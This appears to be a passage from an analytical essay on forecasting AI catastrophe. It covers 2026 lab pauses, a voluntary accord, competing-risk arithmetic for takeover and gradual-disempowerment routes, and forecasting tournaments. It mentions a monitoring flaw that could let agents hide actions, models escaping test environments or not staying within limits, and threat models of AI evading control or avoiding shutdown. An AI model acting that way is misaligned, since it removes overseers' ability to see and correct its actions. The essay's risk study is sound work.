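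That pause produced more than a patch for the original error, which is some evidence against the worry about hidden symptoms. Flaws in monitoring support the worry, because they reduce the number of warnings people see without reducing the danger. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

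OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Cancelling a release keeps a risky model from the public, but it delays later milestones only if the company also stops using the model for its own research.

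The US government's main response was a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and board oversight. Trump called the approach "self-policing". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

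At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these measures limits how fast they may develop AI.

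The longest announced training delay was Anthropic's. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

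According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic also suspended public releases of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

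This delay probably doesn't count as a response to a warning shot. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and described it as a proactive step. The summer's events may have made it easier to justify to employees and investors, but METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed could have done the same. The July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the ability to pace development is also hard to count as a response to a warning shot. According to IFP, its stated reasons were that companies were close to automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous.

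So far the record fits Soares's view of governments fairly well. After incidents that experts took seriously, the White House obtained voluntary promises about oversight but no binding limit on development. The record also supports the commenter who expected companies to act without new laws, although their pauses have lasted weeks rather than the years he hoped for. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), which makes a longer pause by one company unlikely.

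A joint pause would spread the burden, but competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei wants Congress to write the limits into law. IFP worries that a government under pressure after a serious incident might choose a cruder measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

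Faster progress can also cancel out short pauses. If AI help has doubled a company's speed, the company can make up a six-week delay to its old schedule in six weeks.

### What a two-week pause is worth

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much risk a pause of two weeks removes. For a pause at the Automated Coder, with the usual share of computing power going to safety research, the calculation is this:

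1. The cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386.
2. Half a month of safety research adds 0.043 to safety knowledge. This multiplies the later hazard by e^(−0.043), or 0.958, and leaves 1.328.
3. Running the current model for that half month adds 0.001, for a total of 1.329.
4. The risk is 1 − e^(−1.329), or about 73.5 percent.

A company can also move its capability research into safety, as in Gan's year-long pause, or give all its computing power to customers, which halves the speed of learning.

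| Use of computing power during the pause | Risk after a half-month pause | Risk after a six-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| Usual share for safety research | 73.5% | 70.9% |
| Capability research moves to safety | 71.8% | 65.9% |

The six-week pause in the middle row removes 11 percent of the cumulative hazard. The response in the 62.5 percent example removes half. On Gan's figures, that would take nearly four months even with capability research moved to safety. If the companies' behaviour in 2026 is a guide, warnings are quite likely to lead to some response, but a much smaller one than the example assumes.

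These estimates are only illustrative. Gan's yield for safety research is based on judgement, not measurement. He fitted it to a 12-month pause, so a two-week value is an extrapolation, and researchers may barely finish one experiment in that time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, notes that the 75 percent covers only the takeoff period. The pauses of 2026 came before any company had announced an Automated Coder, and some of what researchers learned may not apply to later models.

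The real pauses also differed from the simulated one. OpenAI spent much of its September pause repairing security, which may lower the hazard by a different amount than ordinary safety research does. The August pause covered only some kinds of training.

In Gan's model, a pause also stops development at every frontier company, whereas in 2026 the companies acted separately. If three companies each contribute a third of the hazard and only one pauses for half a month without sharing what it learns, the risk falls from 75 to about 74.5 percent. Publishing the results would bring the reduction closer to that of a joint pause if the other companies used them.

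## Adding several routes to catastrophe into one curve

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes, which need different capability levels and leave people different amounts of time to react. A threat model describes one such route. The estimates of what a pause is worth treat all the routes as a single hazard. To get a single dated curve, a forecaster has to estimate the risk from each route separately and then combine the estimates.

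### Three routes with different thresholds

In a company takeover, AI systems that a developer uses for its own research gain control of the computers that run and train them, perhaps before any public release. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews published threat models, reports that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues list deception, programming and long-term planning among the abilities that would help a misaligned model evade human control. Only the company's staff and outside auditors would be well placed to notice, and they might have months or less.

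In a takeover after deployment, companies, governments and armies already rely on AI systems, which then act together to seize power. Each system may need less ability than in a takeover that starts inside an AI company, because people have already given it access to money, machines and networks. Deployment takes years, so people have more time to spot trouble. But by then, switching off systems that hospitals and power grids depend on may be very disruptive.

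Humans could lose influence gradually, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human workers. If AI replaces those workers, companies that keep people in charge may lose to companies that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape policy in favour of more replacement. The loss could become irreversible over years or decades without a sudden jump in capability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a forecast that includes a long halt should give this route a lower hazard.

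Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't prevent this outcome. A forecast limited to misaligned AI might therefore exclude it, but a forecast of lost human control should include it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control broadly enough to include people passively giving it up.

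*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI can pose an existential risk before it reaches human-level ability, AGI or superintelligence. A forecast that counts risk only from the arrival of AGI would miss any route that opens earlier.

### Adding hazards

Each route has its own hazard rate, which is zero until AI reaches the capability level at which that route becomes possible. The total hazard at any moment is the sum of the hazards of the routes possible at that moment. Lecture notes by Zhou (2026) give the same rule for patients who could die of several causes. The routes' cumulative hazards also add up, and their total is the H in the formula 1 − e^(−H).

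Statisticians call causes of this kind competing risks, because a patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer. Likewise, extinction by one route rules out extinction by another. Andersen, in *Competing Risks as multi state model*, derives the probability that a particular cause comes first. For route j it is

P_j(T) = Σ S(t) × h_j(t) × d, over all short time slices up to T

Here S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t, h_j(t) is the hazard of route j, and d is the length of a slice. Because S(t) depends on every route, changing one route's hazard changes the probability that each later route causes the catastrophe.

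"A 20 percent risk from this route" can therefore mean either the probability of catastrophe if every other route were closed (the stand-alone risk) or the probability that this route is the one that causes the catastrophe. Suppose three routes have risks of 10, 15 and 20 percent.

| How the routes are related | Calculation | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller ones occur only in worlds where the largest does | The largest figure | 20% |
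| Independent | 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 38.8% |
| Mutually exclusive | 10 + 15 + 20 | 45% |

The combined risk is between 20 and 45 percent, however the routes are related. If the figures are stand-alone risks and the routes are independent, it is 38.8 percent. If each figure is the probability that its route comes first, the outcomes are mutually exclusive and the combined risk is 45 percent. A forecaster who collects one estimate per route from different experts needs to know which kind of probability each expert gave.

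### Which route dominates when

As an invented example of how to date the combined risk, suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a constant hazard while it lasts. A company takeover has a stand-alone risk of 10 percent, spread over three years from the start of 2028. A takeover after deployment has a risk of 15 percent over five years from the start of 2031, and a gradual loss of influence has a risk of 20 percent over 20 years from the start of 2033. The table shows how much each route has contributed to the total risk.

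| By end of | Company takeover | Takeover after deployment | Gradual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 2032 | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0 | 15.7% |
| 2035 | 10.0% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 26.0% |
| 2042 | 10.0% | 13.4% | 8.2% | 31.6% |
| 2052 | 10.0% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 38.8% |

Company takeover accounts for all the risk up to 2030, and takeover after deployment accounts for most of the new risk in 2031–35. After that, all the new risk comes from gradual loss. Gradual loss ends up contributing the most, although its hazard is only about a third of that of either other route while those routes are active. It contributes 15.4 points instead of the 20 it would contribute alone because in some worlds another catastrophe comes first.

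A single constant hazard from 2028 to 2052 could give the same final total, but the risk would be 5.7 percent by 2030 and 14.5 percent by 2035, compared with 10 and 26 percent in the table.

Competing risks also reduce the benefit of closing a route. If perfect security inside companies prevented the company takeover, the 2052 total would fall to 32 percent, a drop of 6.8 points instead of 10, because one of the other two catastrophes would later happen in some of the scenarios where that takeover was prevented.

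The example fixes the date when each route opens. If the dates are uncertain, the forecaster averages the results over the possible sets of dates, as with a single milestone. Averaging the hazards first would overstate the risk. The dates should also move together in these sets, since faster AI progress would bring all three forward.

### Routes that share an alignment failure

The assumption that the two takeovers are independent is hard to defend. A company that fails to align the model it uses for research may well sell the same model, or a similar one trained by the same methods, to everyone else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which AI agents doing safety research make correlated errors, and lists shared weights, architectures, training data and training pressures among the causes. Safeguards can fail together too. *AI Alignment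 Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different alignment techniques share ways of failing, though it describes its analysis as exploratory. If they do, a company that uses several of them has less protection than it would if they failed independently.

A common factor is one uncertain quantity that raises or lowers several hazards together. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, the stand-alone risks of the three routes are 40, 60 and 80 percent, and if it is easy, they are all zero. The averages are still 10, 15 and 20 percent. The combined risk if alignment is hard is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 95.2 percent, so the overall risk is a quarter of that, 23.8 percent. In a less extreme case, alignment has a 50 percent chance of being hard, and the risks are 20, 30 and 40 percent if it is hard and zero if it is easy. The overall risk is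 then 33.2 percent.

Gradual loss may not belong in this group, because it could happen with aligned systems. The next table uses the 25 percent chance and the dates from the earlier example.

| By end of | All routes independent | Only the two takeovers share the factor | All three share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2035 | 26.0% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| 2042 | 31.6% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
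| 2052 | 38.8% | 35.2% | 23.8% |

Correlation between the routes makes no difference by 2030, because only one route is open. By 2052, the total changes by more than 11 points depending on whether gradual loss shares the alignment failure.

As with the stages of a milestone chain, survival is evidence that alignment is easy. If no company takeover has happened by the end of 2030, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 25 to about 17 percent, and the risk of a takeover after deployment falls from 15 to 10 percent. The forecaster can still add the hazards, as long as they update each one on this evidence.

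*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews two more general tools for dependence. A Bayesian network represents causes as linked nodes, so one node for "the AI is misaligned" could feed into several routes. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. A modeller can choose each distribution separately and then choose a copula to link them (*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, 2025). Here, each route would have its own distribution of catastrophe dates, and the copula would determine how often early dates on one route go with early dates on another.

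The main attraction of a single common factor is that it avoids estimating every pairwise correlation, and the number of these grows quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Most current models assume independence instead, which the paper calls "rarely justified". But modeling correlations explicitly can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose.

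Data can't settle the matter either. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, discusses the example of heart disease and cancer. If the two diseases share risk factors that the model leaves out, a person's death from heart disease is probably evidence about their risk of cancer. But a 1975 result by Anastasios Tsiatis shows that the assumption of independence can't be tested, because each person dies only once. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have the same problem, and they have no past catastrophes to use as data. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing them. For the invented example, that means publishing all three columns of the table.

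### Which scenario researchers think most likely

Forecasters could estimate the relative likelihood of the routes from a survey, but the main one dates from August 2020. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which scenario had happened, and 75 replied.

| Scenario in the survey | Nearest route above |
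|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world | Company takeover |
| Many AIs learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Takeover after deployment |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want | Gradual loss |
| AI makes a war between humans worse | None |
| People deliberately misuse AI | None |

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other scenarios". Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, while 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

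The medians don't work as shares of the total risk because they add up to at most 82.5 percent. The means work better, at 15 to 18 percent for each listed scenario and 25 percent for other scenarios. The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios 50 percent in total, so about half of the existential risk these researchers see from AI may not belong in a forecast limited to misaligned AI. The survey has no dates or overall probability, so its results can be used to divide up a total but not to produce a curve.

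Later surveys have not filled the gap. The main question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked only for an overall figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one participant, Tim van Erven, criticised the survey for not specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or the timeframe. Grace replied that it was still important to know whether most researchers were concerned. Both points are fair, but a dated forecast needs the details van Erven wanted, because it can't assign a single overall figure to separate capability thresholds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) says that data on which scenarios experts find most plausible were still lacking.

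### Double counting and unlisted routes

The 2020 survey's organisers conceded in replies to readers that it was unclear whether its scenarios excluded one another. The three routes may also overlap. Suppose a model becomes misaligned inside a company, hides this, and takes control after its release. If this scenario accounts for five percentage points of both the 10 percent risk of a company takeover and the 15 percent risk of a takeover after deployment, the two routes have a combined risk of 20 percent, not 25. Treating them as independent gives 23.5 percent, which is also too high.

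The simplest remedy is to assign each story to one route according to where people lose control. Under that rule, this model counts only toward takeover after deployment. Christiano's breakdown similarly avoids double counting because its parts don't overlap.

The opposite error is to leave routes out. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that many current methods may give lower bounds because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can still show which listed route is the most dangerous, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Loss of control is especially hard to cover because there are no past cases to learn from.

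The 2020 survey suggests how large the gap might be. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, and most of those that respondents described had no public write-up. Apart from the sudden takeover by a single AI, almost all the scenarios the survey covered had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. If unlisted routes make up a fifth of the cumulative hazard, the 38.8 percent in the example becomes 45.9 percent, and if they make up a quarter, it becomes 48 percent. These corrections assume that unlisted routes are independent of the listed ones, so unlisted routes add less if they share the same alignment failure with the listed ones.

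Unlisted routes are even harder to date, because nobody can estimate the threshold of a route they haven't thought of. Spreading the extra fifth in proportion to the listed hazards raises the 2030 figure from 10 to 12.3 percent, but an unlisted route that opened before 2028 could add much more to the early years.

### Outcomes with and without a prior catastrophe

On 8 October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published an analysis that separates the routes without giving them probabilities. It considers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. It divides the probability that at least one of them happens into two parts:

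P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Here, a catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if one happens. The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a disaster. With invented numbers, a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and a Q of 80 percent give a 6 percent chance of a permanent outcome following a catastrophe. Adding 5 percent for permanent outcomes without a catastrophe gives 11 percent, so a forecast that considered only disasters would miss nearly half of the risk in this example.

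The two parts can't overlap, so adding their probabilities is always correct, even if their causes interact. But they don't correspond to sudden and gradual routes, because an AI could take over suddenly without a civilisation-scale disaster.

According to the analysis, the chances of avoiding each permanent outcome should not be multiplied together. Suppose that, after a catastrophe, the risks of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are 10, 15 and 20 percent. Multiplying the chances of avoiding them gives a 61.2 percent chance of avoiding all three. But extinction would also end civilisation and human influence, so its 10 points are already included in both of the other risks. The chance of avoiding all three is therefore between 75 and 80 percent, depending on how much collapse and disempowerment overlap in cases where humanity survives.

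A regulator who tracks only the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent could mistake a helpful safeguard for a harmful one. Suppose a safeguard prevents a third of the catastrophes in the example with the 30 percent chance, mostly ones from which people would have recovered. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 30 to 20 percent, and the chance of a permanent one falls from 6 to 5 percent. But the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent rises from 20 to 25 percent.

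Sienicki and Sienicki list contributing factors for four mechanisms: autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. Autonomy and strategic competence appear only in the list for autonomous misalignment, but AI capability, access to outside systems and weak safeguards appear in all four. Weak safeguards could therefore contribute to both a misuse disaster and a misaligned takeover, even if the two had nothing else in common. Sienicki and Sienicki do not settle how to combine the four mechanisms, and they state that their scores are not calibrated probabilities.

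Turning this framework into a dated forecast would require separate dates for the catastrophe and the permanent outcome. People might still be able to recover decades after a disaster in 2032, so a curve for the disaster could rise long before a curve for permanent loss. Failure to recover by a certain year also doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. For that case, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting the probability that people haven't recovered by the stated date, which a forecaster can do without deciding whether the loss is permanent.

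## Forecasts that state the risk by year

Few forecasters have given a probability of AI catastrophe for more than one date. The best-known exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the same people forecast the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The Institute rewarded people for persuading others as well as for accuracy. It stopped collecting forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

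Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explained the two outcomes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. Extinction, for the tournament's purposes, also includes leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The AI questions require AI to cause the deaths but don't require it to be misaligned, so the answers may include deliberate misuse. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

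| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a tenth of humanity | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The next table shows how the yearly risk in each forecast changes over time. Each figure is calculated by converting the probabilities to cumulative hazards, then dividing the increase between two dates by the number of years between them. The table also includes the superforecasters' figures for a nuclear catastrophe, which they put at 0.5, 1.83 and 4 percent by the same dates.

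| Average hazard per year | Forecasters | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031–50 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |

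The nuclear hazard hardly changes over the century, as expected of a state risk from weapons that already exist. The AI hazard rises about 30-fold after 2030 for the superforecasters and nearly sixfold for the experts. Both groups evidently thought that the AI of the 2020s could not cause such damage but that later AI might. Both groups' hazard of an AI catastrophe is highest in 2031–50 and somewhat lower afterwards, which fits a dangerous period that people may get through.

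The experts' extinction hazard also peaks in 2031–50, but the superforecasters' is nearly five times higher after 2050 than before. The superforecasters put 92 percent of the century's cumulative extinction hazard after 2050, compared with 64 percent for the experts. Teams that argued for low extinction figures stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places and how little reason an AI would have to try. This might explain why superforecasters expected extinction to require a much later and more powerful AI.

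Forecasts for three dates don't show how the risk is spread over the years between them. The experts' average of 0.24 percent a year for 2031–50 could reflect a steady risk over those 20 years or a two-year takeoff that accounts for nearly all of the risk. The medians at different dates may also come from different people, so the curve in the table may not match any single participant's forecast.

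### Disagreement about dates and disagreement about danger

A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, or that transformative AI had arrived by then. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. It defined transformative AI as AI that pushes world economic output at least 15 percent above its previous record within a year. The table compares the answers with the same respondents' tournament forecasts.

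| Extinction risk | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters more than quadrupled their risk estimate for 2100 when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. They had given AGI only a 13 percent chance of arriving by then, and transformative AI less than 4 percent. Their lower estimate therefore came partly from expecting AI to arrive later. But timelines explain only a modest part of the gap between the two groups, because the experts' estimate was still six times as high when both assumed AGI by 2070.

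The extra century narrows the gap much more, because it triples the superforecasters' figure and barely changes the experts'. In the notation for combining arrival dates with conditional risk, the two groups disagree less about r, the chance that catastrophe ever follows, than about F, how soon it comes. An expert who expects catastrophe within a few decades of AGI and a superforecaster who expects it within a century or two would give very different probabilities for 2100.

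The comparison is flawed, though, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction from any cause, while the tournament question asked about extinction caused by AI. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 1 percent chance and the median expert across all fields gave it 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These match the answers that assume AGI by 2070, so the answers, read literally, imply that AGI makes almost no difference to human survival. I doubt the respondents meant that, since AI was the superforecasters' largest single source of extinction risk. They probably took the question to be about AI, but the size of the increase in risk is uncertain.

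### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Institute tried to find the source of the disagreement by having 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

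In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why their estimates changed. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement.

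Under the study's definition of powerful AI, the two groups disagreed about how dangerous it would be, not about when it would arrive. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. Dividing each group's risk estimate by that chance gives the risk if AI reaches this milestone, which is at most 0.13 percent for the sceptics and at most 23 percent for the concerned.

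The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expected centuries to pass between AI that can do nearly all paid cognitive work and this shift. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this gap is still not well explained. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that many niche tasks would still require people.

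The two groups came close to agreeing about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. This is a broader set of outcomes than the existential catastrophe they forecast for 2100, so subtracting the 2100 figures from the thousand-year figures does not give the risk after 2100. Someone who saw only the longer-term forecasts would not know that the two groups' forecasts for this century differed by a factor of more than 150.

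The project also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The escapes of summer 2026 are close to the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics said would change their minds, but breaking out of a test environment isn't the same as resisting shutdown.

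McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. The interviews produced 75 questions. Having many questions helps, but the basic difficulty remains, because people who disagree this much would already agree more if a single answer due by 2030 could settle the matter.

Readers of the Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group relied more on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that the group has to, because it is predicting a break with history, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future have a poor record, and that one which doesn't persuade people chosen for their good predictions is probably not strong enough to overcome that record. Both points are reasonable, but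 a good record on ordinary questions is less informative about an unprecedented event, so I give some weight to the superforecasters not being persuaded but don't treat it as decisive.

### The 2026 panel

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Each person answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, and the hazards follow from them:

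| AI progress up to 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard 2031–50 | Yearly hazard 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, because rapid progress both raises the risk and moves it earlier.

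Even in the rapid scenario, where AI is at least as good as the best humans by 2030, the median expert puts half of the century's cumulative risk after 2050. Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of takeover and put almost all of it within ten years of powerful AI. Both forecasts could be right, because a takeover could spare most people, but they would lead someone planning safety research to opposite conclusions about urgency.

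A forecast of what will happen also needs the probability of each scenario. The panel's experts were asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress, which leaves 49 percent for a moderate scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's 2025 announcement of the panel, reported these answers as the chances that the average expert gave each scenario. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, and that 23 percent of colleagues would call it rapid, would also have answered 23 percent for rapid progress.

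If the numbers are good enough to use as probabilities, and the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the other two, the overall risk is 0.3 to 0.7 percent by 2030, 1.9 to 3.9 percent by 2050 and 3.8 to 7.8 percent by 2100. The 2022 experts gave 0.35, 5 and 12 percent for the same years. The panel's figure for 2100 is lower than the 2022 experts' figure even if everyone expects rapid progress, although AI advanced faster in the four years between the forecasts than most people had predicted. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the Institute recruited the two groups separately. About 42 percent of the 2022 experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

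The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, an even chance that it happens by 2035, which together imply about 31 percent by 2035. The experts' cumulative hazard for the smaller event by 2050 is roughly 20 to 100 times their hazard for the catastrophe, depending on the scenario. In the model of warning shots, a ratio that high would give people many chances to respond. Some panellists likewise expected such events to bring protective laws before a tenth of humanity died. However, the most common cause they named was AI errors in critical infrastructure, and a power cut caused by a faulty system wouldn't teach people much about misalignment.

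### Samotsvety and the AI safety leaders

Other groups have given far higher figures for 2100 than the tournament's superforecasters, who gave a 2.13 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI by then. In 2022, for example, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming that no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because people can survive a takeover. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, most of them within a few years. That average implies at least a 44 percent chance that a takeover would kill a tenth or more. (If fewer than a tenth died in more than 56 percent of takeovers, the average could not reach half even if everyone died in the rest.) If his guess is right, Samotsvety's 25 percent corresponds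 to a chance of at least 11 percent that AI kills a tenth or more of humanity. That minimum is close to the tournament experts' 12 percent and five times the superforecasters' figure.

Samotsvety's members are strong forecasters too, so people on both sides of the gap have good records. A reader of the tournament's announcement pointed out that Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and Metaculus for consistently strong results in his forecasting contests, and that both gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample is tiny.

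The newest survey of AI safety leaders produced similar numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones.

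The question didn't mention AI, and respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. The organisers acknowledge that people who work on existential risk usually already believe the risk is serious. One critic said that the meeting favoured a single school of thought and that attendees had received memos promoting some of the views they then reported.

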